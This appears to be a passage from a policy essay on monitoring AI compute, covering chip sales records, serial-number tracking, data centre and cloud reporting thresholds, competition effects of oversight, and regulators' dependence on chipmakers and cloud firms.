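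Electricity meters are even cruder. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be 0.015% of the power used by a 1-gigawatt campus. Frontier training runs are now far larger, but a meter for the whole site still wouldn't show whether the electricity was going to training, inference or a climate simulation.

Oversight also depends on where the chips are, because only a government with authority over a data centre can inspect it. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The United States could therefore regulate most of this computing power directly, while control over chip factories depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

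### Which combinations close the gaps?

The easiest improvement is to track merchant sales as well as custom orders. Reports from Nvidia and AMD would raise coverage from about 25% to about 95%, and most of the rest would be Huawei's. An overseer would then know the first buyer of nearly every AI chip made outside China.

To follow the chips further, the overseer could compare what packagers make with what data centres report:

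chips made = chips installed + chips in stock or transit + chips scrapped + chips missing

In practice, the second term on the right is large enough to hide the last. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 4 million were not yet running if installation takes three months, and 8 million if it takes six. Nvidia also had around 700,000 H200s in stock, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the top of that range is less than the 4 million that a three-month installation time could account for.

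Totals alone would therefore not reveal smuggling. The overseer would need a serial number for each chip and the date it left the packager. A chip still missing from every data centre's list a year later would be worth asking about, even if millions of newer chips were legitimately in transit.

Data centre operators would also have to report who uses their chips, whatever the type of contract. DeepMind doesn't rent from Google as an outside customer does, and Anthropic will get some TPUs without going through Google's cloud. A rule that covered only cloud rental would miss both.

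Cloud companies could catch customers who split their work among them by keeping a shared count of each customer's chip-hours. Suppose an H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and runs at 40% of that. A training run would need about 7 million chip-hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a developer divided the run equally among four clouds, each would see about 1.7 million chip-hours, or a quarter of the threshold, so a cloud company that raised an alarm at half the threshold would miss it. Splitting a training run this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange data over long distances, but a developer could more easily divide up its experiments or inference.

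Serial numbers from packagers, sales records from vendors and reports from data centres about their users would together cover most of the world's computing capacity, without singling out custom chips. Monitoring custom orders as well would give earlier notice, a better understanding of unfamiliar designs and a chance to agree on security features before the circuit is fixed.

No combination of these methods would work inside China without the government's cooperation, though outsiders can estimate the size of large sites. Epoch AI calculates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

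### Effects on competition

AI infrastructure already has few suppliers at each stage and high barriers to entry, according to the OECD. Oversight could raise those barriers, depending on how regulators choose which companies to cover.

A reporting duty, like chip design, costs small buyers more per chip because they spread a fixed cost over fewer chips. If compliance cost $5 million per design, a firm that orders 6,250 chips would pay $800 a chip, and one that orders 900,000 would pay less than $6. A reporting threshold of 20,000 chips would exempt the first firm, and the duty would hardly burden the second. The threshold would also exempt most companies that only rent computing power, so the duty would fall mainly on the firms best able to pay for it.

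Lists of approved designers are more likely to protect incumbents. The largest commissioning firms got onto the first US list without applying, whereas a newcomer has to wait for a decision. When merchant chips improve by 60% a year, a three-month wait reduces the performance of a newcomer's custom chip relative to merchant chips from 0.8 to 0.71. At the illustrative prices used earlier, that raises the break-even volume for a $300 million design from 25,000 chips to about 32,000.

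A newcomer could avoid the wait for approval by hiring an approved design partner such as Broadcom, but that would give even more business to a company that already dominates chip design services. Provisional status for applicants should help, as long as the government rules on each application before that status expires. Published criteria would also help, because a newcomer could judge its chances of approval before spending money on a design.

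A register that showed competitors each other's planned chip volumes would make it easier for them to coordinate prices or output. The OECD warns that collusion may become more likely as parts of the industry mature, particularly where there are few companies. An overseer should therefore publish only totals, after a delay.

The same records could help competition authorities. The OECD is concerned about partnerships and hiring deals that extend a company's market power but are too small or unusual to trigger a merger review. A register that showed who financed, supplied and used each group of chips would make such relationships easier to find. Anthropic, for example, depends on Google for the design of many of its chips and on Broadcom for supply and credit.

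### Relying on the companies being watched

Governments depend on these companies for technical advice. In the dispute over whether exported chips can be tracked, for example, the industry's public statement conflicted with what Nvidia reportedly said in private. A government without its own engineers would have trouble deciding which to believe.

Governments also depend on them for supply. The United States could hardly punish TSMC, for example, by banning American companies from using its factories. It would have to rely on fines, inspections and the prosecution of individuals. ASML would be just as difficult to cut off. When a control point has only a few companies, they are easier to monitor but harder to punish. Data centres are more numerous, so a government could suspend one site without stopping the industry, but American agencies also buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft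 and Oracle.

Financial ties are a further problem because they link companies whose records an overseer would want to check against each other. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that, to sell TPUs, Google had agreed by July 2026 to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own. If an overseer wanted to check how many TPUs Anthropic was using, Google and Anthropic's lender, Broadcom, would both have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. They wouldn't necessarily lie, but memory makers and electricity companies would be more independent sources.

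The OECD recommends that competition authorities build expertise in AI computing through research and recruitment, and an overseer of chips should do the same. Epoch AI, a small outside group, has learned a lot from public evidence, but without company records it initially overcounted Trainium2 chips. An overseer would need legal access to those records and engineers who could interpret them, and it would have to compete with chip companies to hire those engineers.
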